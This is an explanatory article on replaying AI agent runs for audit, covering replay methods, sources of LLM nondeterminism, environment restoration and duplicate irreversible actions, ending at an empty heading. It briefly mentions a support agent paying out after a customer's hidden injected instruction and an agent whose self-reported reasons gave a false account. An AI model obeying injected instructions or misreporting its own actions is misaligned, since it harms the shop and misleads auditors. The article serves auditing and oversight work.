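# Replaying AI agent runs for audit: exact replay, causal replay and counterfactual simulation compared

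## What does it mean to replay an AI agent's run?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment. Replaying one of its runs means running a finished episode again, in whole or in part, to find out what happened and why. Programmers have replayed ordinary software since the 1980s. Replaying agents is newer, and the word "replay" covers several procedures that yield different kinds of evidence, which matters when an auditor is investigating a payment that has already been sent.

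### What an agent is and what it leaves behind

Willison (2025) gives this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) produces text one piece at a time. It cannot open a database or move money itself, but it can write a request for a tool. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop runs until a stopping condition is met. Because the model receives the earlier conversation on each pass, past tool results serve as its short-term memory, and an outdated result at the second step can affect every later step.

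A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one such episode: what the model was shown, what it did, what came back, and the outcome. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here aₖ is the action at step k, and oₖ is the result the tool returned. The state sₖ is the model's entire input at that step, which consists of its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The last term, y, scores the outcome between 0 and 1 using a rule the investigator chooses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent says about it. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

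An auditor can examine only the record of an agent's run, not the run itself. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) formalizes this distinction by writing the record as C(τ), where C stands for whatever the logging captured. In the paper's experiments, the logging code rewrote the logs of exactly those cases most worth reviewing, where the agent's decision had varied between trials, and left the tool outputs blank.

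A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If the probabilities at some decision are 70% for passing a case to a human and 30% for paying, about three in ten runs with identical inputs will pay. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted models still vary at that setting for numerical reasons.

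### A $400 refund

Take a customer-support agent at an online shop. The case is invented, but the literature has several like it. A customer complains about a purchase, and the agent does the following:

1. It reads the order, which comes to $400.
2. It looks up the shop's refund policy page.
3. It decides on a refund of $400, where the limit is $100.
4. It calls the refund tool, which pays.
5. It writes the customer a polite confirmation.

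By the time an auditor arrives, someone has edited the policy page.

This wouldn't necessarily have set off an alarm, because the refund tool received a valid number. AI Engineer's *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk, describes a similar scenario in stock trading. A user asks to sell $1,000 of stock, the agent enters 1,000 as the number of shares, and the broker's system sells $190,000 worth and reports success.

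The auditor first asks what happened, including which wording of the policy page the agent read and what amount it sent to the tool. The second question is whether it would happen again, because a decision the agent would repeat for every similar customer is a different problem from a decision that comes up by chance once in fifty runs. The auditor will also want to know which step made the difference. Shah, whose own running example is a support agent that pays out after a customer slips it a hidden instruction, regards blaming the refund call as a category error, since the call only carries out a decision from the step before. The shop's managers will ask whether another rule, another model or the new policy page would have stopped the payment.

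*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes the reasons an agent gave at the time as the most detailed account available and also the least reliable. It cites a case in which an auditor who relied on the agent's report would have accepted a false account. It proposes that auditors instead sample decisions, replay them, and report how often the replays match the originals and why any diverge.

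### Three ways to run it again

Replay depends on boundaries, the points where the agent's program takes in something it cannot compute itself, such as a model reply, a tool result, the time or a random number. Between boundaries the program is ordinary code, so the same inputs should give the same behaviour. Replay methods differ in where they get the inputs at the boundaries.

| Method | Taken from the record | Runs live | Supplied by a stand-in model |
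|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Every boundary result | The agent's program code | Nothing |
| Causal replay | The run up to the chosen step | The real agent and the restored environment, from that step on | Nothing |
| Counterfactual simulation | The run up to the change, and sometimes later results that still fit | Often the agent, sometimes nothing | Some of what follows the change: tool responses, users, data or random draws |

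Exact replay runs the agent's program again but serves every boundary result from the record, so nothing new is generated. In the refund case, the program requests the policy page and gets the old text, requests a decision from the model and gets the recorded $400, then calls the refund tool and gets the recorded receipt, so no money moves. The auditor can see the information behind the decision and check what the program did with it, such as whether any code compared the amount with the limit. Exact replay doesn't show whether the model would make the same decision again.

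Chawla and Koul (2026) call this full replay in *Chronicle*. They built their system mainly for a hybrid, cut-point replay, in which some boundaries return recorded results while others run live with new code. A developer at the shop could feed the recorded $400 decision into a refund tool that now has a cap, and check whether the tool blocks it. In a similar case among Chronicle's six test incidents, the size of a refund came from the order's identifier, and the repair was a flat cap. Such a test checks the repair but not the model's decision, which is replayed from the record.

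Causal replay restores the run to the point before a chosen step, changes or redraws that step, and lets the real agent continue live in the restored environment. The recorded part before the step is called the prefix, and what the agent then produces is a continuation. For the refund, the auditor would restore the order database and the old policy page, give the agent its conversation up to the decision, and let it decide again, perhaps fifty times, with the refund tool pointed at a test copy of the payment system. If forty-five of the fifty continuations pay more than $100, the original decision was typical of the agent in that situation, but if only two do, it was unusual.

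Restoration means putting the environment back as it was at an earlier point in the run, and it is usually done in one of two ways. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) saves snapshots of the agent's container, its isolated working environment, at intervals along the run. It then sets a new random seed and gives the agent the recorded messages with nothing added, so that to the agent "it is the same run, resumed". *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching models mid-run, instead starts a fresh container and re-executes the actions taken before the switch.

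An intervention is a deliberate change to the run. Shah lists five, and the mildest only redraws the agent's action from the same model. An investigator can also force a particular action (a $100 refund), replace a tool result (the new policy page for the old), edit the message history, or swap the model from that step on. Since a redraw alone can change the ending, any other intervention needs a control continuation, which starts from the same restored point and omits the intervention. Some papers call this a placebo. *The Replay Gap* pairs every switched continuation with one in which the original model carries on. Without a control, an investigator might credit the new policy page with preventing the refund when the difference came only from random sampling. Restoration can also fail unnoticed, so a careful investigator reports a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored runs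 agree with the original or with a separate reference run. Shah's tool reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

Counterfactual simulation estimates how a run would have gone when a model has to supply part of what follows the change. Suppose a stricter rule leads the agent to offer $100 and ask whether the customer accepts. Neither the record nor a database snapshot contains the customer's answer, because the agent didn't ask this in the original run. A second language model therefore plays the customer, which Anthropic says evaluations of conversational agents often require. Tools can leave the same gap. Khatchadourian points out that a list of canned responses runs out once the agent asks something different. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the model imitates the customer or tool it replaces.

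Published papers use these names inconsistently, especially "counterfactual replay". Shah notes that AgenTracer, a 2025 system with the phrase in its title, replaces an action with a known correct one, whereas Shah's method draws a new action from the same model. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) uses the phrase for a problem that it solves without rerunning anything. It uses a graph of logged events to predict which of them a fixed reference procedure would rate as important. The "counterfactual fork" in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) starts from a frozen digital state and changes one declared factor, and can amount to causal replay. The three columns of the table are a better guide than the label to what such a paper has shown.

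Semantic replay succeeds if it preserves what matters about a run (the decision, the tool calls, the evidence used and the effects), even if some bytes differ. For example, a rerun succeeds if it reads the same policy page and sends the same $400 to the same customer, even if it words the confirmation differently. It fails if it sends the money without opening the policy page, although the payment is the same. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* applies this standard to systems that work from recorded worlds. Replay must rebuild the same authoritative state, but the model need not produce the same tokens. Someone still has to decide what matters. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates matching printed output, matching database changes, passing the task's checker and matching the hidden state that a later program will need, and a rerun can meet one of these requirements and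 miss another.

### Record and replay before agents

The idea of replaying a run comes from debugging. Programmers traditionally find a fault by running the program repeatedly on the same input and narrowing down where it goes wrong. Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux (2000), in *Execution replay and debugging*, explain that this method breaks down when several processes run in parallel, because each run may take a different path. Attaching a debugger can even change the timing enough to make the fault disappear, and such faults are called Heisenbugs. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* credits an early remedy, Instant Replay, to LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey in the mid-1980s. Instant Replay records the run once, then uses the recording to force later executions down the same path.

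Designers found it hard to choose what to record. A tool could save every value the program read from shared memory, but one system that did this, Recap, was impractical because it generated a megabyte of trace per second on a VAX 11/780 minicomputer. Most designers therefore saved only the order of events and let the program recompute the values. They saved full contents only for things that a rerun could not recompute, such as outside input and the time of day. A hosted model's reply cannot be recomputed either, so exact replay of an agent has to store it. Semantic replay also has its roots in this work. Ronsse and colleagues observed that, in practice, the re-execution needs to be equivalent only "as far as the programmer is concerned", and that nobody minds if the inside of a library routine runs differently.

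The landmark modern replay tool is rr, which began at Mozilla. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that its design relies on processors being mostly deterministic. rr records everything that crosses the boundary between a program and the operating system's kernel, mainly the results of system calls and the timing of interruptions, then reruns the program using that recording. The replay reproduces the contents of memory and registers, with a few exceptions. rr runs only one thread at a time so that parallel threads can't race each other. It slows programs with little parallelism by less than a factor of two, and by 2017 many developers used it daily on software as large as Firefox and Chromium.

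This scheme works less well for agents because the behavior under investigation happens outside the replay boundary. A bug in Firefox is inside rr's boundary, in code that the processor executes again, so a developer can stop it, inspect memory and see why it went wrong. The decision to pay $400 came from outside the boundary, as a reply from a model on someone else's servers. Exact replay reproduces that reply but doesn't show why the model gave it. Shah treats the model call as the one irreducible nondeterministic input. Shah found that a local model does replay exactly when it handles a single request stream with a fixed seed, but a company that uses a provider's hosted model doesn't have that option. Calling the model again may well produce a different run. Chawla and Koul point to inference that is not bitwise repeatable, tools that read data which has since changed, and retries that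 alter how many times a step occurs.

An auditor also wants to change something in the run, such as the policy page, and watch what the agent does next. Replay in rr doesn't allow this because there is no working system behind it for the agent to act on. During replay, rr opens no files and performs no file operations. It writes the recorded effects into memory instead, which is enough for examining what already happened.

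Providers have added their own obstacles. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting. It also says that these models return their reasoning in blocks tied to the preceding conversation. An auditor can swap in a different policy page and regenerate everything after it, but keeping the agent's later recorded reasoning causes an error unless the auditor tells the system to discard that reasoning. The blocks also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. An outside auditor who replays the refund conversation from a separate account will still get an answer, but the model will no longer have its earlier reasoning, and the response lists the missing blocks only if the auditor has turned on a beta option.

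## Why does the same model give different answers to the same input?

If the auditor sends the refund agent's model exactly the input it had just before the agent decided to pay $400, the reply may still differ for two unrelated reasons. First, the software that runs the model is usually set to pick each token at random from the model's probabilities. Second, those probabilities shift slightly between calls because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on how busy the server is. An auditor can switch off the random picking where the provider still allows it. The rounding is harder to control, and on a hosted model only the provider can control it.

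### Random draws and seeds

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the random part with a support agent that is choosing its next action. The model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. In their example, "look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask a question" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. (They treat each action as a single token to keep the example small.) The software converts the scores z into probabilities p with the softmax formula, in which T is the temperature:

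pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At temperature T = 1, the four actions have probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the top action's probability to 86.9%, while raising T to 2 reduces it to 45.3%. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so the software picks the action with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

To draw a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. A draw of 0.30 lands in the stretch for looking up the order, while a draw of 0.70 lands in the next stretch, between 0.637 and 0.839, and the agent escalates the case. The number comes from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. The software therefore picks the same token if the seed and the probabilities are the same, but in practice the probabilities often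 differ slightly.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision, the usual format in scientific computing, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Around 10¹⁶ the numbers it can represent are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it back to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

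(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Thinking Machines took eight numbers that cancel out to zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

Language models usually run on much coarser numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, just over half a step, and the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of adding 0.0027 next. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer. A model adds up long lists of products many times for every token it writes, so there are many chances for the order to matter.

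### How other people's requests change an answer

The routines that generate text nearly always add numbers in a fixed order for a given size of input, but the size of their input varies, and the order can vary with it. Thinking Machines rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that the order varies because the thousands of parallel units in a graphics processor (GPU) finish unpredictably. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time.

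A server processes requests from many users together as a batch because this is faster. When the batch is large, each GPU core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a row among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This changes the order of addition, and so the rounding. The number of other people using the service can therefore affect the refund agent's decision, even though nothing from their conversations reaches it.

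Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They ran each text through a model twice alone and then once in a batch. The two solo runs matched on every token, so the differences they found in the batched run came from batching and not from generally unreliable hardware.

Thinking Machines call a computation batch-invariant if each request gets the same result regardless of batch size. They achieved this by rewriting three operations to always add numbers in the same order. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard software splits a long text into enough pieces to keep the available cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines instead fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces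 of 256 and one of 232.

Such small differences usually don't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is well ahead, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, at the same point in the answer, the model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a small model and found that moving from a single request to a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart.

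### How often it happens

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which give the same result for a request however many others are processed alongside it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

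Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out its working before answering), more than 90% of answers to a set of maths problems diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models were affected more than ordinary ones because their outputs are long and often involve near-ties between possible next tokens.

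Runs that produce different text can still reach the same result. On those maths problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across set-ups. On a harder competition test it was about nine points, but that test has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by more than three points.

Batching can change a model's answer, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sent one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer diverged from the solo one at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, and among 128 mixed requests, it matched. When Verma repeated the sweep five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer throughout.

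Verma found much larger and more consistent effects from changing other parts of the serving software. Swapping one attention routine for another changed the text of 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers to 256 maths questions, whereas rerunning with the same routine changed under 1%. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses calculations for text the server has already processed, changed 34% to 47% of answers across three models. Agents resend the growing conversation at every step, so prefix caching suits them well and auditors should expect to encounter it.

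The caching experiment also shows why averages can be of little help in an audit. Overall accuracy barely changed, but with caching on, between 1.1% and 2.0% of questions went from right to wrong, and a similar or somewhat larger share went from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in a benchmark score, but not for an auditor who has to explain one $400 payment.

### How one token becomes a different run

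The chance of divergence grows quickly with output length. If each token independently has a chance p of flipping, a text of n tokens has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one flip. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching flipped about 0.65% of tokens, and answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula predicts that 54% of answers would diverge, and 53.8% did. They cite earlier work that found flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% in larger models. Even at 0.3%, a run of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance of at least one flip, and agents often write far more than that.

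Once a token changes, the model chooses every later token based on slightly different text. In a chatbot, this may only change the wording. In an agent, the harness treats the text as an instruction, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a few tokens separate a call that looks up an order from one that escalates the case. They also give the example of a database query that selects "active" customers in one run and "active" or "pending" customers in another, so the two runs return different sets of customers.

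The tool's answer then becomes part of the next input, so the two runs have different inputs from that point on. If the refund agent starts its reply with "I'll refund" in one run and "I'll check" in another, in the second run it may call a lookup tool, read the $100 limit and never pay. The auditor learns very little from comparing the runs token by token after that point.

### What deterministic serving offers, and what it costs

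A company that runs its own model can now remove most of this variation. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, both have an optional batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, AMD's Instinct line and some Intel hardware. An older version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H and B series. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a single option, off by default, and includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

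Deterministic inference is slower. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU at 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with their better deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown for SGLang's deterministic mode at launch, 34% with two of its three attention routines. In a test with 50 trials, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while deterministic mode produced one for every prompt. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It would suit an auditor, who needs perhaps fifty continuations and can wait for them. However, the original run probably happened in normal mode, on a batch nobody recorded, so deterministic reruns will match each other but may not match the original.

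Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, even for a company with its own servers. The seed fixes the number the software draws, but rounding moves the boundaries between the stretches on the line, so a draw close to a boundary can land on the other side. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how far token probabilities move between runs for four models on NVIDIA and Huawei hardware. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. They suggest that the token probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate how easily an answer could change between runs. If the refund agent's log included those probabilities, an auditor could see whether the decision to pay was close without rerunning the agent.

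SGLang therefore combines seeds with its batch-invariant routines. It uses the seed to compute a fixed amount of noise for each candidate token, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same input, seed and temperature then give the same token, whatever else is in the batch.

Batch invariance does not remove every source of variation. Large models run across several GPUs, and changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which their results are combined. Batch-invariant routines do not solve this, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. At launch, SGLang's mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs but needed more work for larger groups. Thinking Machines say that a different GPU or software version may also change the numbers. Verma's list of what to record for an identical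 rerun includes the exact model and tokenizer, software and driver versions, the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the attention routine, the state of the cache and the other requests in the batch. Verma describes these controls as necessary but not sufficient.

More precise arithmetic is another option, but FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. MarginGate, a 2026 method that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe, recomputes only the near-ties. It made one 8-billion-parameter model's answers repeatable while rechecking 18.56% of steps.

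Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead. They fine-tuned small models, of about half a billion parameters or fewer, with a penalty whenever the two leading scores were too close:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ⁽¹⁾ − ℓ⁽²⁾))

L_CE is the usual training loss, which rewards correct predictions. ℓ⁽¹⁾ and ℓ⁽²⁾ are the two highest scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The margin m is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding shifts, because rounding can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at once. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced token flips by 35% and the share of diverging maths answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, but it fell less with smaller margins.

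The training made near-ties rarer, but the remaining flips happened at gaps of the same typical size as before, because the hardware's rounding hadn't changed. The benefit also didn't carry over from maths to programming problems. The method can't help with a past incident, because the retrained model is not the one that paid the refund.

In these measurements, one model showed no batching effect on texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 shifted its scores at more than half of all steps, while a batch of 32 had no effect. An auditor who tested only at 512 tokens would have wrongly concluded that the system was deterministic.

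*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that identical output is the wrong goal, because a model defines a range of possible answers and fixing a single one hides rare but dangerous behaviour. It reports that safety tests based on single deterministic runs underestimate such risks. This argument is strong when the auditor wants to know whether the refund would happen again. If the live agent drew its decisions at random and paid 30% of the time, greedy decoding would show it never paying. Answering that question takes many reruns at the temperature the live agent used. Deterministic serving is more useful for comparing two versions of a run, because any difference between them must then come from the change the auditor made.

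### What an outside auditor cannot control

Most of these remedies require access to the servers. An auditor of an agent built on a hosted model has much less to work with:

| What affects the reply | Company running its own model | Outside auditor of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Can set the seed and temperature | May have neither setting, or a seed without a guarantee |
| Batch, cache and attention routine | Can fix them or use a deterministic mode | No control, and usually no record |
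| Type and number of GPUs | Can record and match them | No control |
| Model weights | Can keep a copy | The provider can update or retire them |
| Earlier reasoning | Can save the full text | May get a summary, an encrypted block or nothing |

Joshi and colleagues note that providers may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name. The auditor then calls the new version unknowingly and attributes its different behaviour to chance or to the edited policy page. A dated version name reduces this risk if the provider offers one and the agent's developers used it. OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind each reply, but Joshi and colleagues point out that in 2024 OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results. A changed fingerprint shows that a comparison is unsafe, but the auditor can't use it to restore the old configuration.

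Anthropic's 5.2 models limit temperature settings and the reuse of earlier reasoning, which adds to the difficulty. Without a temperature setting, an auditor can't rely on being able to turn off random sampling. Losing the reasoning is worse, because a rerun without it starts from a different input even if the auditor restores everything else.

Once a provider withdraws a model, the auditor can no longer rerun the refund decision on it, and a newer model's decision is evidence about the newer model, not the withdrawn one. Exact replay still works because it uses the recorded reply. Anyone who may need live continuations has to run them while the model is still available. Companies whose agents use open-weight models can avoid this problem by keeping the weights and the software that ran them.

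## Can the tools, data and clock be put back as they were?

To make the refund agent decide again under the same conditions, the auditor needs the original model and also has to rebuild the systems around it. The auditor can usually restore files and databases if someone saved them, but login sessions expire, search results change, the clock advances and other people keep using the same systems. Some actions, such as the $400 payment, take effect in systems the auditor can't restore at all.

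### What a checkpoint leaves out

Most tools that restore an agent restore only part of what it depended on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe an agent as a set of components that each have their own state, such as the conversation, the files and the running programs. After a rollback at time t, the agent resumes from a combination:

X = (S_saved, S_other, Wₜ)

S_saved is the state that the checkpoint recorded. S_other is the state of the remaining components, and Wₜ is the outside world at the time of the rollback, including remote services and other people. The refund agent might resume with its conversation from the day of the incident, a temporary folder that someone has since emptied, and a payment provider that already lists the refund, a combination that never existed at any one time.

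Wu and colleagues tested five systems that save different amounts of state. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and task progress but not the files. The agents Hermes and Cline save project files but not running programs. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated machines called sandboxes, saves a sandbox's files and memory together. In 67% of 1,735 task runs, restoring a randomly chosen checkpoint brought back the wrong version of some relevant internal state. This never happened with E2B, but in 55 of its 347 runs the saved state relied on something outside the sandbox that had since changed.

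The files and the conversation must also come from the same moment. Otherwise the conversation may record a test passing on code that is no longer there. Cline lets users restore the two separately, and Hermes rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation. Wu and colleagues found mismatched files and conversations in 70% of runs with these two systems and in none with the other three. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, avoids the problem by restarting runs only from points where the files were saved after all of a turn's tool calls had finished and the saved conversation includes their results.

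Even the conversation can be hard to recover, because many harnesses shorten older messages to save space. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace for testing agents. The market is kept in a database that is easy to save, but the paper reports that logs and workspace files alone were not enough to recover the harness's state exactly. *Business Arena* uses its own harness, which saves the messages in the shortened form that the model received.

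### Snapshot and restore

A snapshot copies the state of a running system so that someone can load it later. Older methods copy everything, which takes too long to do after every step. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how much changes between one step of a coding agent and the next: about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes:

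1. It waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply.
2. It makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer, so the old files stay intact.
3. It duplicates the agent's process and freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until one of them changes something.
4. To restore, it discards the current process, switches back to the old file layers and starts a new duplicate of the frozen process.

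A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, short enough to finish while the agent waits for the model, and a restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. A comparison system that copied the files, restarted the agent and re-executed its commands took 14.2 seconds per restore. An auditor who wants fifty continuations would spend about a tenth of a second on restores, instead of about twelve minutes with the comparison system.

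DeltaBox is fast, but it restores only the agent's process and one managed set of files. The sandbox's operating-system kernel and other files stay as they are. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes on remote servers, and it may break connections to them. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to check these connections after a restore and reconnect where necessary. The greatest limitation for an audit is that somebody must have taken the snapshot before the incident.

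### Re-executing the recorded actions

An auditor who has no snapshot from the right moment can instead start a fresh copy of the original environment and carry out the recorded actions in order, without calling the model. This only works if the same actions produce the same results, so the auditor should compare each result with the record. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online shop. Before they change anything in a run, their software re-executes every earlier action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte.

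A replay should match the original run perfectly in a simulation designed to be deterministic, but a real environment gives fewer guarantees. A command that installs the latest version of a package will install whichever version is latest at the time of the replay, and a command that sends an e-mail will send it again. Two actions that ran in parallel may also finish in the opposite order, so that one reads a file before the other has changed it. The auditor can run them one at a time in their original order if that order was recorded.

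Sometimes even the starting environment is lost. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which turns records of real coding sessions into tests, uses language-model agents to reconstruct it. One agent builds and starts an environment, and the system replays the recorded tool calls in it. Another agent compares each result with the original, and others correct the files or install what was missing. The process repeats until the differences disappear or the budget runs out. This method can recover only what the recorded session revealed. If the original agent never opened a file, nothing in the record shows its contents, and a continuation that opens it will get something different from the original.

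### Serving archived responses

The auditor can also leave the outside systems alone and answer the agent's requests from the record. The risk is giving a recorded answer to a request that differs from the original. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) guards against this by checking the position and content of every request before the chosen step against the record, and stopping if one is missing, out of order or different. The part before the chosen step matched exactly in all 1,608 attempts on 536 failed runs.

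After that step, the live agent may ask for something that nobody recorded. Suppose the refund agent originally read one policy page, and the record includes its text. If a continuation follows a link to a second page, the auditor needs a copy from the day of the original run. A public web archive may have one, but archives save pages at irregular intervals and usually miss those behind a login. Search results are harder to recover, because search engines don't generally let users run a new query against last month's index. Letting the agent use the live web would mix old and new information. The agent might find the edited policy, or a complaint about the refund it is deciding on.

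### The clock and other people

Agents often refer to a time without stating it. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their runs whose meaning depended on outside circumstances. The most common was "now", with 222 uses. If the refund agent noted that an order was "currently" within the return period, that note may be false by the time of the audit. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual date or version.

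A simulated clock can help by intercepting a program's requests for the time and returning a time the auditor has chosen. The auditor can hold the clock still, but then sessions never expire and timeouts never happen. If the clock runs on from the original time, a model that replies more slowly than before may push a later step past a deadline. Remote servers also use their own clocks, so a login token that looks valid inside the sandbox may have expired on the server. Login tokens can cause replays to fail even when the clock is fixed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* found that only 1 of 30 runs with repeated logins replayed successfully until the random numbers that set the tokens' expiry times were also controlled.

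A database copy from the day of the incident restores what other users had done by then, but not what they did next. If a colleague closed the customer's ticket while the refund agent was working, the auditor can apply that change again at the same point, which is reasonable as long as the continuation resembles the original run. But if the agent now asks the colleague for approval for the first time, there is no recorded answer.

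### Payments, e-mails and other irreversible actions

Restoring an agent to a point before a payment can cause a second payment, because the agent no longer has any record of the first. Saving the record before making the payment doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96. When it saved first and acted afterwards, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened.

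Payment services often prevent duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same identifier. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes the caller will repeat its request exactly. A restored agent writes its request again from scratch and may create a new identifier, in which case the service treats it as a new payment. In a test with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs made a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restore.

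Continuations may repeat refunds and e-mails, so they need a test copy of the payment system and a mailbox that never delivers anything. In ReplayRCA's back office, refunds and e-mails are only entries in a data structure, so repeating them does no harm. Reversing real payments afterwards is a poor substitute for a test copy, because the reversal appears in the customer's history as another transaction, and the next continuation may read it.

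Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the amount and recipient were the same, the agent would get the recorded response and no money would move. Otherwise, the system would block the request until somebody explicitly started a new branch. They had tested the problem but not yet built this solution, and the language model could make mistakes in the comparison. The recorded receipt also helps only if the agent repeats its decision, because a receipt for $400 would mislead an agent that now refunds $100.

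### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

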